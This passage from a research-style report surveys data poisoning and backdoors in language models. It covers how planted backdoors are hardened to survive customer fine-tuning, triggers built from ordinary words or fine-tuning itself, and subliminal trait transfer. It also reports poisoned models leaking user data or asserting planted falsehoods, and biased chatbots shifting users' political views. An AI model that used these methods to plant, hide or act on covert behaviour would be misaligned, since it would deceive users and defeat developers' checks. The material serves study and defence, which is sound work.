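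The table gives the share of 100 triggered test cases in which the agent sent the file. It also includes models that the researchers had prepared before release to resist further training.

| Model (weights) | Freshly planted | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Prepared: after fine-tuning | Prepared: after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
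| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Most of the weakening of the backdoor happened during fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning had little further effect. A 20% success rate is still dangerous if an agent encounters the trigger often. If the encounters were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%.

The preparation relies on a simple approximation. Let L be the backdoor's error, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behaviour. Let b be the gradient of L, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest, and let g be the same for the customer's clean data. After one step of clean training with learning rate η,

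L(after) ≈ L(before) − η(g · b).

If g and b point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive, and training on clean data also strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it. If they are at right angles, clean training has no effect on it, as in the toy model where clean examples never contained the trigger word. An attacker can therefore make the backdoor more likely to survive by starting with a very low L and moving the model to a place where the two gradients conflict less. Zhan and colleagues did both before release, without access to the customer's data.

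This required full control of the model file, which someone who plants web pages doesn't have. The backdoored 30-billion-weight model was also much worse at programming, which a customer might notice. The clean version solved 33.7% of a set of 300 software tasks, while the backdoored versions solved 6.7% without the preparation and 5.3% with it. The smaller models were already so weak at programming that the same comparison is of little use for them.

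### Triggers made of ordinary words

Anyone reading a code file would notice an odd comment, but a trigger can also be a combination of ordinary terms. Matsuoka describes an attack called Back-Reveal, in which researchers fine-tuned three models to leak stored user information when two or three chosen words occurred together. These combinations triggered the leak more than 96% of the time on average, while ordinary text triggered it less than 0.3% of the time. The Back-Reveal triggers were everyday subject terms, but names that appear together in the news only after some event could serve as an event trigger in the same way.

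How long a backdoor stays hidden depends partly on how often ordinary requests trigger it by accident. If that rate were 0.1%, a service that handles 100,000 requests a day would trigger the backdoor about 100 times a day. The owner might overlook these cases, but the backdoor would not be dormant. To stay hidden for long, a backdoor needs a rarer trigger than it would need to pass a test of a few hundred prompts.

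*Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes another way to use common words as triggers. Most backdoors act as soon as the trigger appears, so an everyday word would expose them quickly. In the paper's prototype, the backdoor behaviour starts only some time after the trigger appears. The prototype is a proof of concept, but it suggests that testing a model once with the right word may not reveal a backdoor.

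### Behaviour that a customer's fine-tuning activates

An attacker can also make fine-tuning the trigger. *Watch your steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, FAB ("finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors"). The attacker publishes an open model that behaves well in tests, and the planted behaviour appears after a customer fine-tunes the model on harmless data.

To build such a model, the attacker simulates the customer. At every training step, the attacker copies the model, fine-tunes the copy for 50 steps on general-purpose instructions, and measures how strongly the copy shows the planted behaviour. The attacker also adds random noise to the weights and repeats the measurement, to allow for customers who train differently. A third measurement shows how far the published model's answers have moved from those of a harmless one. Training then reduces the weighted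 sum

a × L_reg(θ) + b × L_adv(ft(θ)) + c × L_adv(θ + ε),

where θ stands for the weights, ft(θ) for the weights after simulated fine-tuning and ε for the noise. L_reg is low when the published model looks harmless, L_adv is low when the altered copy misbehaves, and a, b and c set the balance. Training therefore looks for weights that behave well themselves but turn bad when fine-tuning shifts them a little.

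In one test, the planted behaviour was to mention "McDonald" in answers. Phi-2, a small open model from Microsoft, did so in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, it did so in 65.3% of answers with maths data, 47.2% with programming data and 43.8% with medical questions. With general instructions, which directly teach ordinary answering, the rate was 0.6%. In a variant, fine-tuning activated a backdoor that also needed a keyword in the prompt, so the behaviour would appear only after both the fine-tuning and the keyword.

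FAB's success varied widely with the customer's fine-tuning choices in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on a 1-billion-weight Llama model, although they describe the attack as remarkably robust to such choices. Under the standard settings, fine-tuning on medical questions produced the phrase in 43.6% of answers. This fell to 4.8% with a learning rate one-fifth as high, 8.8% with a popular fine-tuning method that uses fewer computing resources, and 0.4% with a different optimiser. They argue that an attacker needs only some customers to trigger the behaviour, which is reasonable if thousands download the model but less so if the attack has one target. They tested no model above 3 billion weights.

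Safety can also decline after fine-tuning without any attack. A normal Llama model with 3 billion weights complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning and 42.7% after training on harmless programming data. The FAB version's compliance rose from 3.1% to 89.9%. A customer who saw only that safety had fallen could not infer sabotage.

Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, extended FAB to agents and published a defence in October. Their attack hid several harmful behaviours in one model. Before fine-tuning, an agent with 4 billion weights took the planted harmful actions in 1.0% of test cases across cybercrime, disinformation and fraud. Fine-tuning on harmless examples of tool use raised this to 98.7%.

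The defence relies on a FAB attacker having to publish a model that behaves safely. Before fine-tuning, the customer collects 50 harmful requests and records the model's responses to them. The model also rewrites each request as a harmless one, so that a request to install software from an untrusted link becomes a request to open the official download page. During fine-tuning, the program works out the effect of each weight change in advance and adds a penalty if the change would make the safe response less likely for the harmful request or more likely for the harmless one.

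The table shows how often models poisoned with FAB answered harmful requests or, in the case of agents, took harmful actions.

| Model (weights) | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 chatbot (3 billion) | 3.0% | 92.5% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 chatbot (4 billion) | 0.0% | 61.5% | 1.0% |
| OLMo 3 chatbot (7 billion) | 0.0% | 82.5% | 2.0% |
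| Qwen3 agent (4 billion) | 14.0% | 93.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite 4.2 agent (8 billion) | 13.2% | 90.2% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL agent that reads screens (3 billion) | 23.3% | 80.3% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-VL agent that reads screens (8 billion) | 8.3% | 64.5% | 0.0% |

Under the new method, the models did the customer's task about as well as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. Older defences could keep harm as low, but they often made models refuse too many harmless requests. Mixing safe answers into the training data left the Qwen3 chatbot refusing 44% of them, compared with 2% under the new method.

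However, the defence protects the model's responses to a list of harmful requests, so the customer needs to know roughly what kind of harm to expect. Lee and colleagues didn't test it on planted advertising or slanted opinions, which ordinary questions would bring out but a list of harmful requests might not cover.

### Traits inherited from another model

Developers often train one model on another's output, because generating text is cheaper than paying people to write it. If the older model has a planted slant, its answers may contain the slant, and the newer model may learn it from them. The slant could then remain in the newer model after the developer retires the older one.

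Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that filtering the output for anything suspicious may not work, because of an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and largely repeats their setup. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, then ask it only to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers. They then fine-tune a "student" model on the lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it for its favourite animal. Sometimes it chooses cats much more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

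The numbers seem meaningless to a reader, but the instruction slightly changes which digits the teacher tends to choose. Training adjusts the student's weights to reproduce those choices, and the same weights also affect what the student writes about animals. Cloud and colleagues saw no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. That fits this explanation, since the link between digits and animals would differ between models with different weights.

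Nief and colleagues found further conditions under which the effect fails. They fine-tuned the student with LoRA, a common technique that keeps the original matrices fixed and adds a small correction to each. The correction is a sum of column-times-row terms, like the edit to the Moon-landing fact, and the number of terms is its rank. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak or absent at very low or very high ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights.

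Context mattered just as much. A student of Alibaba's Qwen model was trained at rank 32 with the standard opening instruction, which names it as Qwen. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when that instruction was present and in 12.9% when there was no instruction, close to the untrained model's 8.9%. The instruction therefore worked rather like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one. Llama 3.1 showed no transfer.

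Nief and colleagues claim in their title that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, but this is well supported only for the open models they tested. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The open-model results suggest that hidden inheritance would be unreliable for an attacker, who would have to guess the student's base model, training method and opening instruction. When the training text openly expresses the slant, inheritance doesn't depend on these details, but filters can look for such text.

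### Could an adversary prepare for a crisis years ahead?

Hershkovitz argues that dormant poisoning lets a state plant a failure in a model long before it needs one. His example triggers include a visual pattern on the adversary's vehicles, a sensor environment that arises only when an army mobilises, and a pattern of radio interference that occurs only in conflict. None of these would appear in peacetime tests. Meanwhile, units and agencies would copy, update and share the model, so one compromise could spread. The failure would then come when commanders relied on the model most. He adds that a defender who doesn't know about the poisoning can't deter it by revealing that knowledge or threatening a response.

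Experiments support parts of this argument. A model can behave normally without a trigger, and some backdoors last through further training. But Hershkovitz illustrates the argument with scenarios, and none of his four main case studies involves a model that lay dormant until a crisis. He also cites the FAB paper, which does not fit the argument well. In the basic form of FAB, the planted behavior appears within a few hundred steps of a customer's fine-tuning, whether or not there is a crisis. Only the variant with an added keyword could be held back for later.

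Retraining is one obstacle for the adversary. An army would probably fine-tune an outside model on its own data. In tests by Zhan and colleagues, fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20% when the attacker had not prepared it to survive this step. That might be enough for stealing credentials, where one success in ten attempts is sufficient, but it is much less useful to a planner who needs a targeting system to fail on a particular morning. Preparing the backdoor raised the rate to 76% in the best case, but only for an attacker who had supplied the model file. Poison that arrives through the web has to survive more stages, and the attacker has less influence over each of them.

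Developers often replace models, which can remove the poisoning before it causes harm. Suppose a poisoned model stays in service for one year and the relevant crisis has a 5% chance of occurring in any year. The model then has about a 1 in 20 chance of being in service during a crisis. An adversary who poisoned every new model for ten years would raise that chance to about 40%, but would have to succeed ten times and avoid discovery throughout. Replacement is less of an obstacle where institutions keep old models for years, or where new models are trained on the same contaminated archive.

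The adversary's third difficulty is checking that the poisoning worked. With an open model or a public chatbot, it can enter the trigger and see what happens, though the chatbot's operator may log the test. It can't do this with a closed military system, and even with access, a trigger such as battlefield interference would be hard to reproduce. The adversary could rehearse on similar models, as Gloaguen and colleagues did when they simulated customers. But their results changed greatly with the learning rate and optimiser, which the adversary would have to guess. Few planners would base an operation on an effect they couldn't test.

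A poisoning attempt that takes few resources may still be worthwhile, because the adversary loses little if it fails, and a defender can't easily tell a failed attempt from a successful one. Hershkovitz points out that dormant poisoning leaves defenders unsure whether a model is clean. That doubt could lead an army to distrust an unpoisoned system during a crisis. Matsuoka adds that someone other than the original attacker may be able to use an old backdoor, if its trigger leaks or they discover it.

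Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a related scenario, in which a dormant condition shared by many AI agents activates and they destroy data together. He found experiments or incidents for each component but no documented case of the whole sequence. But a lack of documented cases is weaker evidence of absence for dormant attacks than for other attacks, because an untriggered backdoor causes no incident to document.

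## Can poisoning give a model a lasting bias?

An untriggered bias slants a model's ordinary answers from the day of release, without a keyword or a crisis to activate it. In a larger version of the loan example, a bank trains a model on 100,000 past applications, each with a loan officer's decision to approve or refuse. Officers approved 1,200 of the 2,000 applications from one region, or 60%. An attacker changes 300 of those approvals to refusals, which lowers the rate to 45%. If the model reproduces this pattern, it will approve 45% of applicants from the region instead of 60%.

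The bank then tests the model on clean records. The model rejects an extra 15% of a group that makes up 2% of applicants, so 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.3% of all decisions change. Its accuracy falls by at most 0.3 percentage points, and by less if some of those decisions were wrong before the change.

The attacker has to choose the 300 records with some care. If the false refusals are spread evenly across the region's approved applicants, three in four records for each kind of applicant are still marked "approved", and a model that follows the majority keeps approving them all. If the 300 belong to similar applicants, such as the region's self-employed, the model learns to refuse that kind of applicant and the approval rate falls by the full 15 points.

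A fairness test would do better than the accuracy test if the bank compares the right groups. Suppose the bank approves 45% of applicants from the region and 60% of everyone else. Statistical parity, the simplest measure, compares approval rates and shows a gap of 15 points. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) also describes the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a disadvantaged group's rate of good outcomes should be at least 80% of the advantaged group's. Here the ratio is 75%, so the model fails. If the attacker had changed only 240 approvals, the region's rate would be 48%, the ratio would be exactly 80%, and the model would pass.

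A successor trained on the first model's decisions can inherit its bias, just as a chatbot can inherit bias from an older model's answers. Training the successor on repayment records instead wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the bank has none for people it refused a loan.

### Attacks on ordinary classifiers

Researchers tested such attacks on small models that sort people or images into categories before they turned to chatbots. Solans and colleagues used COMPAS, records on 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, from which a model predicts who will be rearrested within two years. Their program adds a false record, calculates how small changes to the record would alter the trained model, and keeps adjusting the record in the direction that most widens the gap between two groups.

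The gap grew with the share of poisoned records, while accuracy fell more modestly. An attack designed only to reduce accuracy widened the gap far less. The attacker didn't need access to the target model, since false records prepared on a substitute model also worked. But when the attacker had only a substitute, results became erratic above a poison rate of about 20%, and accuracy sometimes fell enough to reveal the attack. Poisoned records prepared for logistic regression had less effect on models built from decision trees.

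Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues (2020), in *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks*, widened gaps between men and women in COMPAS and in datasets on credit and drug use. One of their methods requires no calculation about the model. It adds a false record that matches a real one, including in gender, but has the opposite outcome, so the model learns the wrong result for similar people. The poison rates they discuss, 0.1 and 1, are relative to the clean data and correspond to about 9% and 50% of the combined file. Both are far higher than the 0.3% that the contractor controlled in the loan example.

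Much less poisoned data is enough when the target is a narrow group. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) added 126 mislabelled pictures to a training set of 25,000 (0.5%). The model then misclassified 74% of one cluster of similar images and did about as well as before on everything else. In a model that guesses gender from photographs of faces, 29 false examples alongside 7,000 real ones raised the error in one subgroup by 50%.

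They also poisoned a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They defined subgroups of 10 to 100 people by education, race and gender, and added false records to one subgroup at a time. With one false record for every real member, the model's accuracy fell by 46.7 points in the worst-hit subgroup and by an average of 14.8 points in the ten worst-hit. An attacker could choose to target these most vulnerable subgroups, but a typical subgroup would probably lose less accuracy.

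This attacker can only add records, so the false records must outweigh the true ones. The loan contractor can overwrite true records, so 300 changes have more effect than 300 additions would.

A study of warfarin doses is often cited as evidence of what poisoning could do in medicine. Warfarin is a blood thinner with a narrow margin between too little and too much. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned models that predict a patient's weekly dose from personal details, genes and other medicines. At a poison rate of 20%, the dose predicted by one common type of model changed by at least 139% for half of the patients and at least 359% for a tenth. At 8%, the predicted dose changed by at least 75% for half of the patients.

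The attack aimed to make predictions worse for everybody, and a check against real prescriptions would probably have exposed it, so these effects are alarming but not a hidden bias. A defence that repeatedly refits the model while leaving out the records that fit worst brought the error back to within 1% of the clean model's. The attacks also did less damage to a model of loan interest rates, which already fitted its clean data poorly. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that a poison rate of only 2% still led to unacceptable warfarin doses for some patients, and that a similar defence considerably reduced their number.

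### Planting preferences and false facts in language models

A language model has no approval rate to shift, so researchers test for bias by checking which of two opposite answers gets the higher probability, as Graf and colleagues did with rival companies. Zhang and colleagues, who showed that some backdoors survive safety training, also planted beliefs that need no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of rival products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether Mont Blanc is higher than Mount Everest. For each pair they generated 50 questions with biased answers, put 40 of these into the pre-training data and kept 10 for testing.

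After being fine-tuned into chatbots, poisoned models of every size chose the planted side more often than clean models did, on questions about both products and facts. These questions had not appeared in training. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, one 7-billion-parameter chatbot said Texas was slightly smaller and made up areas for both states that fit this answer.

Zhang and colleagues used a poison rate of 0.1%, or 100 million tokens. If they divided these evenly among their comparisons, each got about a million. They argued that an outsider could reach this rate through Wikipedia, which supplied 4.3% of their training data. Wikipedia makes up a far smaller share of Dolma 3, so an outsider could poison much less of that dataset this way.

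Developers also update finished models by continuing to pre-train them on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested whether such an update can replace a fact the model has already learned. They paired 52 well-known facts with plausible falsehoods, such as gold having atomic number 78 instead of 79. They wrote both versions as news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and academic prose, then continued training four models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on this text alone.

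| Share of the training text that gave the false version | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and about 64% in the largest model |

In their abstract, Churina and colleagues claim more than 55% for every share of false text from 50% upwards, but their detailed results don't support this. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models went straight from right answers to wrong ones. When trained only on false text, they gave stable answers at first, then shifted suddenly after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. A developer who checked the model shortly before the shift would have seen little wrong.

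Among standard tests, scores on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and on a test of helpful and harmless answers mostly stayed the same. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell sharply, and the largest models did better at formal logic. The abstract's claim that poisoning left overall performance intact is therefore too strong. Late in training, some models also produced repetitive fragments when asked to justify their false answers, which a user would notice.

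### When a false fact affects a decision

All these tests ask the model directly about the planted claim. People also use models for summaries, plans and recommendations, where a false belief might do more or less damage than the direct answers suggest. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, October 2026) tested how false facts affect a model's decisions. Tian and Rizoiu further trained eight models on text that included 1,000 statements per country of the form "The capital of France is Berlin". For comparison, they trained the same models on the same text with the true capitals.

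Each model then helped play a game. A board shows eight cities, including the true and the false capital. A simple program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program can tolerate one wrong answer. Its rule never changes, so any difference in its choices must come from the model.

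| Model (weights) | Right choices after true statements | Right choices after false statements | Fall in points | Rise in choices of the false capital, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | 56.5% | 34.4% | 22.1 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 88.7% | 85.1% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 91.4% | 87.6% | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 84.7% | 79.2% | 5.5 | 4.4 |
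| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 95.8% | 88.4% | 7.4 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 88.1% | 61.7% | 26.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5 (9 billion) | 99.4% | 96.1% | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Kimi Linear (48 billion) | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 | 3.8 |

Training on the false capital lowered accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. For most of them, the drop is about as large as the variation between the five training runs behind each figure, so the fact that all eight dropped is better evidence than any single small drop. When asked directly, the same models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, so a direct test would have greatly overstated how often the falsehood decided the outcome.

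Most of Gemma's extra wrong choices were cities that the training text had not promoted. Four of the seven questions have different answers for Paris and Berlin. If the model follows the false fact on two of them and the true fact on the other two, its answers fit Paris, Berlin and one unrelated city equally well, and the tie-break may pick the unrelated city. An investigator looking only for "Berlin" would miss these errors.

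Direct tests can also understate the damage. With 500 false statements per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models each still favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the smallest model switched from the right capital to the false one, and 12 of the 18 for the second-smallest model. In these cases, false training had moved the models most of the way towards the false answer without making them favour it.

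General knowledge tests would not have revealed the problem. When Tian and Rizoiu gave one poisoned model 14,042 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, it scored 4.39 points lower than before the extra training. The version trained on true statements fell almost as much, and the 0.31-point difference was small enough to be due to chance. A developer might have attributed the drop to the extra training, which did cause most of it.

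Tian and Rizoiu note that, in medicine, Alber and colleagues (2025) also went beyond question-and-answer tests and used a blinded clinical review to judge the harm in passages their models wrote.

### Whether further training repairs the damage

In Tian and Rizoiu's tests, further training on text without the false claims didn't reduce the false answers. After 2,048 more updates on text that omitted the affected countries, Qwen models gave the false capital for 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. This fits the toy model of a trigger, in which unrelated text has no effect.

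Training on the correct facts restored the direct answers. In one set of experiments, poisoned models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of comparisons after correction. But in the game they chose correctly only 10.8% of the time, below the 12.5% expected from picking a card at random. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%. The poisoned models rarely chose the false capital either, and their yes-or-no answers had become almost unrelated to the questions.

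This result comes from three runs with one type of model, in which the poisoning replaced true statements with false ones. When the researchers instead added false statements beside the true ones, corrected models still chose correctly 82.7% of the time, sometimes doing better than clean models and sometimes worse. Llama and Gemma models lost accuracy in the game after correction even when they had not been poisoned. Repeated rounds of training can evidently damage a model's reasoning about a subject, and poisoning sometimes makes the damage much worse, but it's unclear how often.

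Churina and colleagues tried a different repair. They copied internal signals from the clean model into the poisoned one as it answered, which restored the correct preference for up to 56.8% of the affected facts. This worked best in the last layers and less well for facts that the poisoning had changed most. It requires a clean copy of the model, so it is more useful for finding where a false fact takes effect than for fixing a model whose history is unknown.

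### Why the results on persistence disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived instruction training, whereas most of the effect faded in the larger models that Graf and colleagues poisoned with simulated web comments. Both groups used poisoning rates of up to 0.1%, and even some of the same product pairs. The form of the poison may explain part of the difference. Unlike ordinary web comments, Zhang and colleagues' poison consisted of conversations between a user and an assistant, in the formats of five existing chatbots, so that it would still work after a developer had turned the model into a chatbot.

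Churina and colleagues did no instruction training after training on falsehoods, so their high rates of false answers come from a kind of model that most people would never use. Tian and Rizoiu also mainly tested models straight after training on falsehoods, although several of these had already been through instruction training.

Poison rates also measure different things in different studies. The 300 changed labels in the loan example are 0.3% of the file, 15% of the region's records and 25% of its approvals. The first figure is comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 0.1%, and the second with the ratios in the subpopulation attacks. The 10% to 100% in *Layer of Truth* is the share of false statements among all the statements about a few facts, which could be a tiny share of a normal training set. As with dilution of the loan records, that local share probably matters more than the overall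 one. It doesn't fully determine the result, because what a model learned earlier also affects its answers. Fewer than a third of the answers were false when half of the statements were.

The effect of model size is harder to determine. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear pattern for beliefs. In *Layer of Truth* the largest model was the most affected. In the capitals game the smallest Qwen2.5 model was affected much more than the larger ones, but Gemma, with 9 billion weights, was affected most of all. Other factors varied along with size in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their larger models were less thoroughly trained, with about 14 tokens per weight for the largest and 165 for the smallest. They also warn that their models had only 5% of a full training run.

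Finally, researchers disagree partly because they define persistence differently. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson over the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters, and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When the poisoned models were asked for summaries and briefings about the fires, 15 of their 36 answers included the claim of arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183, and others gave 13, 18 or 133.

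As training continued, replies that gave exactly 183 as the number of people charged over deliberate fires fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48. The models also made two simple decisions that depended on whether the number exceeded 50 or 100, and their wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Some of these errors were not due to the posts, since models trained on unrelated text got 68 of 96 wrong. But testing only for the original number would have suggested that the poison was nearly gone.

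In another experiment, the researchers varied the wording and the number separately. Text that said "arrests for arson" but gave the correct number, 24, led models to assert arson arrests in 58.3% of answers. Text with the inflated number and the correct legal description never led them to do so. The false story came from the wording, so checking a model's figures would not have caught it.

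## Could a covertly biased model deepen social division?

A planted bias can deepen social division only if the model gives slanted answers (for example, an inflated count of arson arrests), the answers change a user's mind, the model persuades enough users, and the changes push groups of people further apart. Researchers have measured slanted answers and changed minds in controlled experiments. Any estimate of how many people a slanted model would persuade is still an extrapolation, and none of the experiments below measured whether such a model left a community more divided.

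Division can mean that two groups hold views that are further apart, distrust each other more, or stop agreeing on basic facts. Most of the evidence concerns views on an issue.

### A slant on one topic

An attacker can try to influence opinion without making a model give wrong answers. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) trained text-generation, summarisation and translation models to adopt a chosen tone whenever a chosen word appeared in the input. A news summariser, for example, might flatter a politician whenever an article named him.

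A news article has many acceptable summaries, and the altered model produces one that suits the attacker. Standard scores, which count the words and phrases that a model's summary shares with a human-written one, stayed close to normal, while scores for the attacker's chosen tone rose by 20–30%. The slant also passed to other models when the researchers poisoned those models' training data or built them from a slanted model.

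The politician's name is a trigger, but readers supply it when they ask about the news, so the method falls between a backdoor and an untriggered bias. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also devised a test that finds such a slant from a model's outputs alone, if the tester has a list of names to try. They measured the tone of the text, not its effect on readers.

### How much one user changes

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had a writing assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3, which suggested how to continue as they typed. Hidden instructions steered the suggestions towards the view that social media is good for one group, and towards the view that it is bad for the other. People in both groups were about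 twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the view their assistant had been instructed to promote.

Everyone then answered a survey without the assistant. Of those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided writers. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. Psychologists would call these effects small, but the whole task took about six minutes.

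Haste explains only part of the effect. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and the slant still influenced the posts of those who spent four to six minutes writing. Only 10% of participants who agreed with the assistant's slant, and 30% of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced. The study had no group with a neutral assistant, but simply having an assistant can't explain why the two versions moved people in opposite directions.

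A biased chatbot can also influence partisans' political decisions, which might be harder to shift. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats used a GPT-3.5 chatbot that was neutral, liberal or conservative, without being told that it might be biased. In one task, they acted as a city's mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans, then made a final budget after discussing their first one with the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative chatbot cut education by an average of 5.7 points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

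About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised its bias. Recognising it made no significant difference to how far they moved, although the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

The largest experiments tested models that argued openly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. The study covered 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, shifted ratings by 11.8 points relative to a control group. The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which shifted ratings by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to persuade. Tailoring the arguments to the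 individual added less than one point.

When the researchers told that version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that the share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up. AI systems also out-persuaded elite debaters by 4.6 points, apparently because they could supply far more claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had received coaching.

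These models argued for one side throughout conversations that often lasted about ten minutes. A covertly biased model would more often slant its answer to a question that someone asked for another reason, so its effect per conversation would probably be smaller.

### Learning a bias through repeated use

Some users may absorb a model's bias and apply it when working without the model. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder. Fifty people answered "more sad" 53% of the time, and an image classifier trained on those answers classified sets as "more sad" 65% of the time.

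A new group of 50 people then judged 300 sets. In each round they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and could change theirs. Before they began seeing the classifier's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. In the last 50 rounds, their first answers were "more sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these first answers before seeing the classifier's answer for that round, so they had learned its bias and were not just copying it. A group that saw other people's answers instead did not shift in this way.

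In another of their experiments, people looked at pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They then picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, and chose a white man 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4% before they saw the pictures. The choices of a comparison group that looked at abstract patterns did not change significantly.

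Repeated contact with an algorithm can also help. In Glickman and Sharot's study, people who worked with an accurate algorithm on a task about moving dots became more accurate themselves. Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these changes outlasted the session.

### How quickly the effects fade

Two follow-ups measured how long the persuasive effects lasted. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. For the 2026 work, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 participants in September, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

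Effects on behaviour faded too. AI had persuaded people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers had. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable.

The two attitude studies together suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If the effect shrank by 60% every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but the later study found that 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants.

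A biased assistant that someone uses every week could renew the effect before it fades. If each month of use added one point and 40% of the accumulated shift survived into the next month, the total would settle at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 points. These numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up in this way, and people might tire of the arguments.

### From one user to many

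The average shift in a population depends on how many people use the model and how many of them raise the subject. Suppose that half of all adults use a biased model, a tenth of those users discuss a particular issue with it, and each person who does so is left with a shift of 1.9 points. The population average then moves by 0.5 × 0.1 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. Using the immediate effect of 12.9 points instead gives about 0.6 points. The shares of users are invented, but the calculation shows how an effect that is large in an experiment can be small when averaged over a population.

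Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week and that some of them discuss politics. But the experiments' participants were paid volunteers, and nobody knows how many other people would have a long political argument with a chatbot. The evidence for older media is better. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that Fox News, after its arrival in 1996, persuaded between 3% and 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. However, those viewers chose the channel, and its political leaning was widely known.

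### When a model's output becomes training data

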